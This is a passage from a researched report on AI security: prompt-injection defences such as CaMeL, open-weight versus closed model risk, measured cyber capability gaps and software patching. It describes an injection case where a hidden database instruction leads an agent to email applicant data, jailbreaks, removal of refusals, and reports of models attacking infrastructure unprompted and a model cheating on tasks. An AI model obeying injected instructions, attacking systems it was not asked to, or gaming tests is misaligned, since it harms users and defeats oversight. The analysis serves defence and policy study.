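CaMeL's security rules also reduce the number of ordinary tasks it completes. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used test of prompt injection. Without the rules, it completed 67% of ordinary tasks using GPT-5.2 and 71% using MiMo-v2.5, and a few attacks succeeded. With the rules, it stopped every attack in the runs that finished, but completed only 37.5% of ordinary tasks with either model. The test probably overstates the loss somewhat, because a real user could approve some of the actions that the rules block.

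Other researchers got different results on the full set of 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) reported that CaMeL completed 49 of them using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL completed only 29, compared with 59 for the rival design proposed there, although none of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded. The tests used different models and adaptations of CaMeL, so no single figure is reliable. *ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL was also significantly slower than simpler defences, because it writes longer programs.

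Recent models may still need this protection. In a large public competition, attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model they faced. When Peters-Gill and colleagues attacked assistants without CaMeL, they succeeded 36% of the time against GPT-4.1 but never in 949 attempts against GPT-5.5. They caution that the GPT-5.5 result may reflect the attacks used in the test more than the model's own resistance.

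### What CaMeL leaves open

Someone has to write and maintain CaMeL's rules. If the rules require approval too often, users may start agreeing to everything. Willison mentions that even Troy Hunt, a security researcher, had recently fallen for a phishing attack while jet-lagged.

The guarantee also fails when several assistants work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one CaMeL agent read a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and a third directed them both. A user asked it to send Julie a summary of the applicants on Slack. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outsider. The directing agent copied the summary, including this instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent trusted the whole request, so it sent the email.

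In the researchers' solution, agents send each other instructions and data separately, and the receiving agent plans its actions without seeing the data. This stopped every attack in their tests. On the industrial tasks, it lowered performance by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

Garby and colleagues found errors in how CaMeL tracks data. For example, inserting untrusted text into a longer piece of text could make CaMeL treat it as trusted. They built an alternative, Randori, with a computer-checked proof that its interpreter tracks data correctly. Randori also lets the planning model make exceptions for particular untrusted data, but only before the model has seen any untrusted data. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the ordinary banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL with its rules on.

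Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. Both times, the user had told the assistant to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a fraudulent request. Tracking where data came from can't distinguish a real bill from a forged one in the same file. Without the exception that allows such payments, Randori blocks the fraud but also can't pay a genuine bill.

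CaMeL checks each action only when the plan reaches it, so it can miss problems with the plan as a whole. For example, a security team might require its assistant to close or escalate every incident report it opens. The assistant could break this rule by leaving a report open, which a check on each action would not catch. Before any tool runs, CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, maps every path the plan could take and looks for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the planning model gets a description of the problem and tries again. OpenAI also turned to monitoring whole sequences of actions after incidents with a long-running model of its own. It paused internal use, then rebuilt the safeguards around defence in depth.

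Assistants that operate an ordinary computer screen are harder to protect, because the planning model can't predict what will appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the model plan in advance for many possible situations. The plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with 5 for CaMeL on AgentDojo, and the system kept at most 57% of leading models' performance. Attackers couldn't add actions to a plan, but they could influence which of its existing actions the assistant took. For instance, if the plan includes closing any cookie notice, an attacker can get the assistant to click on an advertisement by disguising it as a cookie notice.

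### The same model on an attacker's computer

All of these designs protect the person who runs the application. Suppose the accountant's assistant uses an open-weight model. The attacker downloads the same model, connects it to tools for browsing the web, running code and sending email, and tells it to write a different malicious message for each of 10,000 accountants. The attacker's application has no approval step, list of trusted addresses or outside monitoring, and the attacker can train away any refusals. The attacker might also install CaMeL to stop a victim's reply from hijacking the operation.

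The accountant's narrow permissions still limit the damage when one of these messages arrives. But they don't help firms that haven't set up similar ones, and nobody can add them to the attacker's copy. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that zero trust has the same limit, since an organization can't impose its internal policies on outsiders.

### Whether the system matters more than the weights

EHO Musings' *Open vs. Closed Weights* (2026), a newsletter post from August, argues that the system around a model matters much more than whether its weights are open. Its author was responding to Chinese developers, including Z.AI, that had called American closed models dangerous. The post gives a formula that came out of a conversation with GPT-5.6 Sol:

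risk ∝ (reasoning × tools × authority × connectivity × persistence × scale) / (containment × monitoring × policy enforcement)

On this view, the weights determine how well a model reasons, and the surrounding system determines everything else. The post compares a capable model to an earthquake, which is dangerous but kills fewer people where builders have prepared for it. Nobody has measured these quantities or shown that they multiply, so the formula is only an illustration.

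As evidence, the post quotes a finding from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that a model can be much less prone to compromise infrastructure in a normal deployment. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI tested how readily a model would attack computer infrastructure while working on ExploitGym, a set of difficult hacking tasks. It found that this tendency "can drop over 100x" with ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt. The harness is the software that runs the model and connects it to tools, and the system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model reads first.

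"Can drop" is weaker than a claim about the usual effect. OpenAI's post doesn't give the rates behind the comparison. The rate could have fallen from 50% to less than 0.5%, or from 1% to less than 0.01%, and the first would leave a much more dangerous system. The post also doesn't separate the effect of the harness from that of the system prompt. A harness can block an action, whereas a system prompt can only tell the model not to attempt it, so the figure doesn't show how much of the improvement came from enforced limits.

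The test also measured how often models attacked infrastructure that nobody had told them to attack. The result is good evidence that a careful company can make such behaviour much rarer, but it covers only deployments run by someone who wants them to be safe. An attacker would leave out the production harness and write a system prompt that asks for the attack. OpenAI warns that others may use comparable models "deliberately to carry out attacks".

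EHO Musings concedes much of this, writing "open weights == no controls". The formula points to the same problem: if containment, monitoring and policy enforcement each reduce the risk tenfold in a careful deployment, and so a thousandfold together, an attacker who leaves out all three undoes the whole reduction. Open weights therefore matter even if the formula is right, because they let the attacker decide which controls to include.

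The argument is much stronger as advice to a company choosing a model for its email assistant. The assistant's permissions probably matter more than whether the model's weights are open, and even a company that wants a safe deployment can neglect those permissions. OpenAI had monitors that could have caught its models' behaviour before the models reached Hugging Face, but it wasn't running them on those tests.

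## How long limits on access last and what the delay buys

An attacker who has a model's weights decides which controls to keep, so a developer that wants its controls to last has to keep the weights private. But no developer has stayed far ahead of its rivals for long. Withholding a model therefore mostly gives potential victims time to prepare.

### The case for restricting access

Monitoring, patches and account bans make an attacker's work slower and riskier, but a developer loses these tools when it releases a model for download. Someone planning a break-in with a hosted model may have to send the company hundreds of requests, any of which could reveal the plan. With a downloaded copy, the same person can practise in private for months.

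Restricting access also makes a mistake easier to correct. Suppose a developer can't tell whether its new model would help criminals much. If it withholds the model for six months and the model turns out to be harmless, the developer can then publish it, and honest users have lost six months' use. If it publishes at once and the model turns out to be dangerous, the developer can do very little. So waiting can be worthwhile even for a developer that thinks release is probably safe, as long as it expects to learn something in the meantime.

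In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, proposed restricting access to AI as a long-term strategy against terrorists and other malicious users. They called it nonproliferation, after the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The policy researcher Helen Toner describes its three pillars in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Governments would track advanced chips to keep them from people who might train a dangerous model, companies would secure the weights of dangerous models against theft, and developers would build in safeguards that make a model less likely to help with an attack.

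Toner accepts most of the reasoning behind lasting nonproliferation. She agrees that AI may make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release new biological weapons, that some people would try, and that society isn't ready to stop them reliably. She also agrees that a single attack could kill thousands or even millions of people. But she rejects the conclusion that only lasting nonproliferation can manage the danger, because she expects it to fail and to become very intrusive while failing.

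### Theft, jailbreaks and distillation

Stealing a model's weights spares a thief nearly all the cost of training it and lets them use the model without restrictions or monitoring. RAND (2024), an American research organization that interviewed 32 security and AI experts, cites a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4 and puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, meaning how its parts fit together, but that is little enough information for an engineer to memorize, and it may be possible to infer it from the structure of the weights.

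The weights are easier to guard than that, partly because of their size. A file of several terabytes takes time to copy, and a company can watch for large transfers. Most employees and services only need to run the model, so the company can make them use it through interfaces that resist copying. But it can't disconnect the computers that hold the weights, because customers expect the model to be online. RAND sorts attackers into five classes by skill and resources and describes a level of security for each, the highest meant to withstand high-priority operations by nation-states. A company that is well protected against criminal gangs could still lose its weights to an intelligence agency.

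RAND counted one clear case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The models were made by Meta and Mistral, and both companies had shared the weights with selected outsiders before the leaks. A developer that wants trusted partners to test a dangerous model should therefore let them use a hosted copy, if it can, instead of sending them the weights.

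A jailbreak is less serious than a theft, because it gives the attacker some dangerous answers but leaves the developer in control of the model. How often jailbreaks work depends a good deal on the developer. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past the safeguards on Z.AI's model between 64% and 100% of the time, and never got past those on Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, and they chose the techniques, so the comparison may make Claude look safer than it is. Claude can be jailbroken, as the events of June showed.

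Distillation lets a rival copy some of a closed model's abilities from its answers, without stealing the weights. An April 2026 White House memorandum said models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer always the case. Lebovic's example is the hacking skills of Z.AI's GLM-5.1.

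The argument resumed in July, after the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's work to make Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain why the model was comparatively weak at hacking. That is plausible, because a distilled model learns most about the subjects on which it gets answers, and Fable 5 blocks many requests about hacking. If so, the safeguards on a closed model also limit what models distilled from it can learn.

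But labs that copy other models can also improve their own models' hacking skills without distillation. Z.AI trained GLM-5.3 partly by having it practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. On CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, the model scored 84.5%, beating Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Ending distillation completely would have slowed Z.AI only to the extent that it depended on copying.

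### Why a given ability gets cheaper

Toner's main objection to nonproliferation is that once someone has reached a certain level of AI ability, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly, even if nobody steals or copies anything. The cost of training the world's best model, meanwhile, keeps rising. She therefore distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target concerns whichever models are currently the most advanced, for example when a government wants to know who could build the next one. A fixed-capability target concerns a particular ability, such as helping a novice to hack the power grid, no matter how far the frontier has moved.

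Export controls on chips suit the first kind of target, since training a frontier model may take hundreds of thousands of advanced chips and few buyers can hide that many. They work poorly for the second kind, because small models soon catch up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. A government that wanted to keep an ability from everyone would soon have to monitor home computers.

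Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. At first, governments could track large stocks of uranium and the few plants able to enrich it. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Nuclear technology hasn't developed that way, which is one reason nonproliferation has been feasible for so long.

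This is a convincing argument against trying to restrict a fixed ability for decades. It is much weaker against a delay of a year, when an equivalent model may still cost a great deal to train and perhaps only a handful of companies can do it. Researchers can measure how long such a delay lasts in practice.

### Measuring the gap on hacking

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones on cyber tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

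AISI gives an open-weight model a set of tests, looks for the closed model that did about equally well, and counts the months between their release dates. It used two kinds of test.

The first was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as finding vulnerabilities, reverse engineering programs and breaking ciphers. AISI rated 18 of them as suitable for someone technical who knows little about security, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years' experience and 8 for an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI has a newer set of 96 tasks but used these 70 to compare the results with earlier ones.

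The second was "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, and AISI recorded the average number of steps it completed.

| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
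| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |

The headline range comes from GLM-5.2, the better of the two open models. AISI trusts the short tasks more than the simulated networks, because it has many short tasks and only a few networks. It is also hard to tell whether a model stopped during a long attack because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it lost track of what it was doing.

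AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from open-weight models, whereas a determined attacker would, so the tests make these models look weaker than they are. But the simulated networks have no defenders and raise no alarms, which makes every model look more dangerous than it is. Safeguards hardly affected the results. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, but AISI got around this by asking again.

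The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, one full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker can run DeepSeek V4-Pro, the weakest of the three, about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, which may partly make up for its lower skill.

### Later figures

AISI warned that its estimate didn't predict how quickly open-weight models would match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that had made unusually large advances in April. The first evidence came within days, when *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but well below the leading American models. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average,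 compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten runs, while the two best closed models had done so in six and seven.

The difference was larger on ExploitBench, which asks a model to develop attacks using 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The most serious attacks let the attacker run any program on the victim's computer. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reaches a similar conclusion and attributes the remaining gap more to lower reliability over long operations than to missing knowledge.

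These results show why measuring the gap between open and closed models in months can be misleading. An open model that is six months behind is nearly as good if closed models improved slowly over that time, but if they made a big jump, it may only sometimes succeed at tasks that the closed models usually complete.

But the jump didn't protect anyone for long. Fasano and colleagues judged in September that GLM-5.3 had the kind of ability that Mythos Preview introduced about five months earlier. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's next model matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, though neither model completed the hardest one. Moonshot released the model in October and its weights in November.

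| Source | Open-weight models tested | Gap on cyber tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | "Broadly held" since July |

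Lee and Barry of Epoch AI used Epoch's own index of cyber tests, so their slightly longer gap doesn't show that open-weight models fell further behind between July and October. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that Lyptus Research estimated a gap of about 5.7 months, which is also in this range. Lyptus measured ability by how long a human would need for the hardest tasks a model can do, and found that this time had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. On those figures, the best open-weight models can handle hacking tasks about half as long as the best closed ones can. All of these estimates concern hacking, and the gap in biology could be quite different.

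### Adaptation buffers

Toner proposes treating the gap as an adaptation buffer, the time between a dangerous ability first appearing in a few models and becoming widely available. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. She suggests, for example, that governments help the operators of power and water systems rework their security, that software companies build defensive tools with the best models available, and that officials plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. She says she is no security expert and offers these as sketches of the scale of the work needed.

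Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release, and Toner supports the current practice of keeping the most advanced models private for a while. Researchers can also lengthen it by predicting dangerous abilities earlier, so that preparations start sooner. Earlier prediction doesn't reduce honest users' access, since nobody has to withhold a model to forecast what the next one will do.

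Her disagreement with advocates of nonproliferation is smaller than her title implies. When she presses them, many say they want open releases delayed by a year or two so that defenders can prepare. She objects mainly to restricting access to a fixed level of ability indefinitely, and to people who use terrorism to argue for restrictions when their real worry is losing control of AI. Her argument doesn't cover loss of control, and she is much less confident that society could adapt to that.

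Adaptation can also fail. Toner warns that the buffer may be too short, the necessary changes may be too difficult, or several new threats may arrive at once. Someone may also find a way to make models that are already public much better at hacking. Judging by the Lyptus figures, this could happen easily. With the same weights, GPT-5.3-Codex could handle tasks that take a human about 3 hours when it was allowed two million tokens, and tasks that take more than 10 hours when it was allowed ten million. An attacker could get a similar improvement from a downloaded model by spending more money or writing better software around it.

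### What a few months are worth

A lead over attackers protects people only if defenders use it. An unpatched hospital is in danger from whatever attackers can run today, and a better model doesn't help it if only Anthropic and its partners can use that model. For this reason, some supporters of resilience think it is a distraction to argue over whether restricting access provides a lead of four months or seven. They would rather use those months to give defenders much wider access to the best models.

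An imaginary example shows how the length of the lead and the speed of repair work together. Suppose a new closed model can find weaknesses in 10,000 computer systems, and their owners fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems every h months. After t months, the share still exposed is

2^(−t/h)

The table shows this share when an equally capable open-weight model comes out after 4, 7 or 10 months. AISI's current range is 4 to 7 months, and the longest gap it measured in 2025 was 10 months.

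| Lead before the open-weight release | Owners fix half every 2 months | Owners fix half every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 25% exposed | 50% exposed |
| 7 months | 9% exposed | 30% exposed |
| 10 months | 3% exposed | 18% exposed |

With a 4-month lead, attackers would find 2,500 vulnerable systems if owners made repairs quickly and 5,000 if they made them slowly. The result depends only on the ratio of the lead to the repair time, so repairing systems twice as fast has the same effect as doubling the lead. If nobody repairs anything, delaying a release by 10 months only postpones the same harm by 10 months.

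But the example also shows that even a short lead helps. Without one, all 10,000 systems are exposed on the first day, however efficient their owners are. One more month of restriction would lower the slow owners' share from 50% to 42%, leaving 800 fewer systems vulnerable. People who favour making targets resilient should want some restriction, because it gives them time to do so.

Real repairs are slower and less complete than this. If software makers need the first two months to find the flaws and write fixes, a 4-month lead leaves only two months for installing them, and even quick owners will still have half their systems exposed. Some old equipment can never be fixed. If it makes up 10% of systems, a 7-month lead leaves 18% exposed at the faster rate instead of 9%, and no delay can bring the figure below 10%. A criminal who doesn't care whom to rob needs only one exposed system. Owners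 of equipment that can't be fixed have to replace it or disconnect it.

### Who gains from restricted access

Restricting access also gives power to whoever grants it. *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (Stimson Center, 29 June 2026) argues that the response to Mythos was concentrating control over AI in a few companies and government agencies while leaving computer systems as vulnerable as before.

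Only a company that controls access to a model can secretly give some users worse answers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. When a request touched on a risky subject, Anthropic's software passed it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. It did the same with requests that looked like attempts at distillation, but without telling the user. Customers had no way to stop this except by complaining. AI researchers protested that Anthropic was misleading its customers and hampering open research, and Anthropic apologized and made these switches visible on 11 June, two days after the launch.

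Stimson also worries that restriction takes money and attention away from defence. It points out that Mythos can find flaws but people still have to patch them, and that those people already had more reports than they could handle. Meanwhile, the Trump administration had proposed cutting $700 million from the US cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. An executive order of 2 June provided for federal screening of selected frontier models for up to 30 days before release, but was vague about improving security.

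This shows that the government was neglecting defence, but not that restricting models was the cause, since the proposed cuts might well have come anyway. Anthropic gave money and free use of its models to people working on security while it limited access to Mythos. A government could also support defence while restricting models, and screening a few models a year would probably cost far less than $700 million.

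The worry about power is harder to answer. A company that restricts its best model chooses which defenders get it, and a rural hospital is less likely to be chosen than a large bank. Foreign governments have to consider whether Washington might cut them off, which Stimson thinks will push some of them towards Chinese models. Open weights help, though less than their supporters tend to suggest. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, puts Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights alone fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than any ordinary computer has. Most people who want to use such a model will still depend on a company with a data centre, although they can choose among several.

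These drawbacks grow the longer a restriction lasts. A company that controls an ability for five months has some influence over its customers and rivals, and permanent control might give it a great deal of influence over everyone. Stimson concedes that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos as the first model of its kind. It also predicted that an open equivalent would exist within a year, and Anthropic says one existed within three months of that prediction. Stimson and supporters of a short delay therefore disagree mostly about whether governments would let the restrictions lapse.

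### Vetted access and staged release

Developers can try to give defenders a head start in several ways without permanently restricting access to a model. The simplest is vetted access, which Anthropic used for Mythos Preview in April. It gave the model first to a fixed group of companies that run or supply critical infrastructure, and they used it to look for flaws in their own systems. The group has to be large enough to protect the public but small enough that an attacker is unlikely to get in, and each new member increases that risk.

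*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers release weights only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks, and share more capable models under tighter conditions. Governments would meanwhile invest in preparing the public and institutions. The principle is sensible, but no developer can yet show that a safeguard is durable in a very capable open-weight model. Until one can, the evidence would have to show that the model adds little to what attackers already have, or that the likely targets can withstand attacks that use it.

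Özcan and colleagues identify a more basic obstacle: developers have no common standard. One company can judge a model too dangerous to release while another releases something just as dangerous after minimal evaluation. The buffer therefore ends when the least cautious capable developer releases its weights, even if all the others withhold theirs.

Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 delayed the weights by two weeks. In the example above, quick owners would fix about 16% of the vulnerable systems in that time, and slow owners about 8%. The delay is useful, but it is a small fraction of the gap that AISI measured. The two weeks also don't seem to have improved the safeguards much, since Fasano and colleagues got past them easily.

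Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on 24 October and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. It said it had deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights. Maier noted at the time that outsiders couldn't check this until the weights came out. AISI later found that the model matched Mythos 5 on simulated networks, which suggests that it kept plenty of hacking ability despite the reduction, though attacking a network and writing an exploit for a single flaw are different skills.

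Governments can impose restrictions as well as encourage them, and the American order of 12 June was a blunt one. The Commerce Department required a licence to export Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person, even one living in the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The order thus treated using a model on an American company's servers as an export. Stimson observed that it followed a public quarrel between the government and Anthropic over military uses of Claude, which made some people suspect that safety wasn't the only motive.

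When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 to comply, it also had to withdraw Mythos 5 from the vetted partners who were using it for defence. Those partners lost access for 19 days, about a sixth of a 4-month lead, while developers of open-weight models kept catching up.

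## Hardening software when attackers and defenders have the same models

The partners who lost access to Mythos 5 in June were using it to secure their own software. Software should be the easiest target to make resilient, because defenders can find flaws with the same model attackers use, and one repair can reach millions of computers. In a Lawfare column, one writer argues that governments should prepare for everyone to have a model like Mythos 5 on their desk. The writer calls keeping such models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and would rather tighten security across government and business. That plan depends on how fast people can repair software, and AI speeds up some parts of that work much more than others.

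### From discovery to installation

Suppose a program that displays medical scans has a flaw that lets a specially made image file take over any computer that opens the file. To fix the flaw, someone has to find it, confirm that it is real, and tell the program's maintainers. The maintainers have to write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else, and publish it. Then each hospital has to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw, write an exploit (code that uses the flaw to do harm), and get someone to open the file.

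| Step | How AI helps defenders | How AI helps attackers | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | Searches large programs quickly | Does the same | Very little |
| Confirming it | Writes a test that triggers the flaw | Builds the exploit, which is proof enough | Experts weed out false and trivial reports |
| Fixing it | Drafts a repair | Attackers skip this step | Maintainers review and test the repair |
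| Publishing the fix | Helps prepare the new version | Works out the flaw from the fix | Release schedules |
| Installing it | Helps test the update | Attacks anyone who hasn't updated | Busy staff, machines that can't be switched off |

AI helps both attackers and defenders find flaws, and Anderson's symmetry result implies that this needn't favour either side. But Anderson assumed that defenders fix each flaw as soon as they find it. In practice, they now fall behind in the steps after discovery.

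### Project Glasswing

The best evidence on these delays comes from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model could build sophisticated exploits by itself, so Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave it to about 50 partners (including Cisco and Cloudflare) whose software many other organizations rely on. Anthropic added about 150 more partners in June, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

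After a month, most partners had each found hundreds of flaws of high or critical severity, the two most serious grades, and together they had found more than 10,000. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that several partners were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla, which also tested the model, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

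The update doesn't report how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed in total, but it gives figures for a separate project in which Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source programs.

| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Real, though some proved less severe | 1,587 |
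| Real and still rated high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

Anthropic sent some of the 530 reports unchecked because the maintainers asked for them. Maintainers had fixed 14% of the serious flaws they knew about. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

This is partly because researchers normally give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw, and most of that period was still to come. Anthropic also thought it had missed some fixes that maintainers made without announcing them. The share has probably risen a good deal since May. But Anthropic also described a shortage of people to fix flaws. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, maintainers were already dealing with many worthless AI-generated bug reports, and some asked the company to slow down.

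Companies did better with their own code. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this to businesses being able to repair their own programs directly, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a formal disclosure process. Anthropic is reporting on its own products, and the 2,100 may include many minor flaws. Still, the figures suggest that defenders lacked staff more than they lacked powerful models. Giving everyone Mythos Preview in May would have given the same volunteers many more reports to read, unless it also produced fixes they trusted enough to accept quickly.

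### Published fixes as a guide for attackers

A fix can help attackers before it reaches users. Firefox is open source, so anyone can read a fix that Mozilla has added to the code but not yet released. Security researchers call the delay before release the "patch gap". Exploiting it used to take a lot of skill or access to one of the best closed models.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports an Epoch AI test of whether an open-weight model could do this. The researchers gave Z.AI's GLM-5.3 the information that was public when each new version of Firefox came out, and up to 48 hours to build a working exploit. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each time, it built a web page that read a file from the visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker, and the visitor only had to load the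 page. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

Defence in depth helped Firefox but did not stop the attacks. In one attempt, GLM-5.3 noticed an upcoming fix for a memory bug and used the bug to read and change memory inside the browser. Firefox's other protections kept it from the file until, after a series of crashes and failed approaches, it added enough further stages to get around them. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, and they expect the fix to make similar attacks harder in future.

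The researchers spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, mostly on preparation, so a beginner could not have repeated it for $1,000. But once one group has a working set-up, others can copy it. A similar sum spent on Google's Chrome produced no successful attack. Ament and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better prompts or newer models. They also make no claim about whether open-weight models favour attackers overall.

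They advise software makers to keep fixes private until release, and to release them faster. This secrecy is sensible because it has to last only a few days. Firefox and Chrome already update weekly, but a week is still longer than GLM-5.3 needed. Keeping source code private protects programs less than their makers might think, since AI can increasingly turn a finished program back into readable code. Anthropic showed that Mythos could work out flaws from Windows updates in this way.

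The patch gap also complicates the earlier arithmetic, which assumed that each repair only reduced the number of exposed systems. A company that repairs 200 flaws in a month may be giving attackers clues to 200 flaws that remain in the systems of customers who update once a quarter.

### What GLM-5.3 gave attackers

Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights on 25 August, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, about four and a half months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On 29 September, Anthropic published its own study of the model. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, summarizes the two main tests:

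| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Build a complete exploit for a known flaw in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Take full control of an open-source program, 100 tasks | 4% | 6% |

Both models failed most of the time, but an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success. The differences between their results are small enough to be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.6 and the previous GLM model scored zero on the second test, so GLM-5.3 had gained an ability that the best widely available models lacked early in the year. One Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. It found several previously unknown flaws and built a web page that combined them and could read a visitor's files.

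Anthropic competes with Z.AI and benefits if customers and governments consider GLM-5.3 dangerous, but other groups reached similar conclusions. Fasano and colleagues, who did the Anthropic study, cite a 17 September assessment by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks based partly on real incidents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model.

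The evidence that GLM-5.3 has weak safeguards is also fairly consistent. The safeguards failed at least 64% of the time in Anthropic's tests, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks. Ament and colleagues described their attack as a security exercise and got no refusals either, even from Z.AI's own service. Someone who has downloaded the weights can remove the refusals anyway, which Vonk estimates would cost about $1,200.

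Irregular also had researchers plant flaws in open-source code and ask GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code. Scores on such tests therefore probably overstate how well GLM-5.3 would find flaws in a company's private software. They overstate the danger to popular open-source programs less, since an attacker's copy of the model has the same memory of their code.

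Closed models had also improved by July, when British and American officials tested Kimi K3. The strongest closed models could fully exploit about half of the known Chrome flaws in the same benchmark, although the two sets of results may not be directly comparable. Defenders with access to those models probably still had an advantage, but it would have done little for a business that hadn't installed the previous month's updates.

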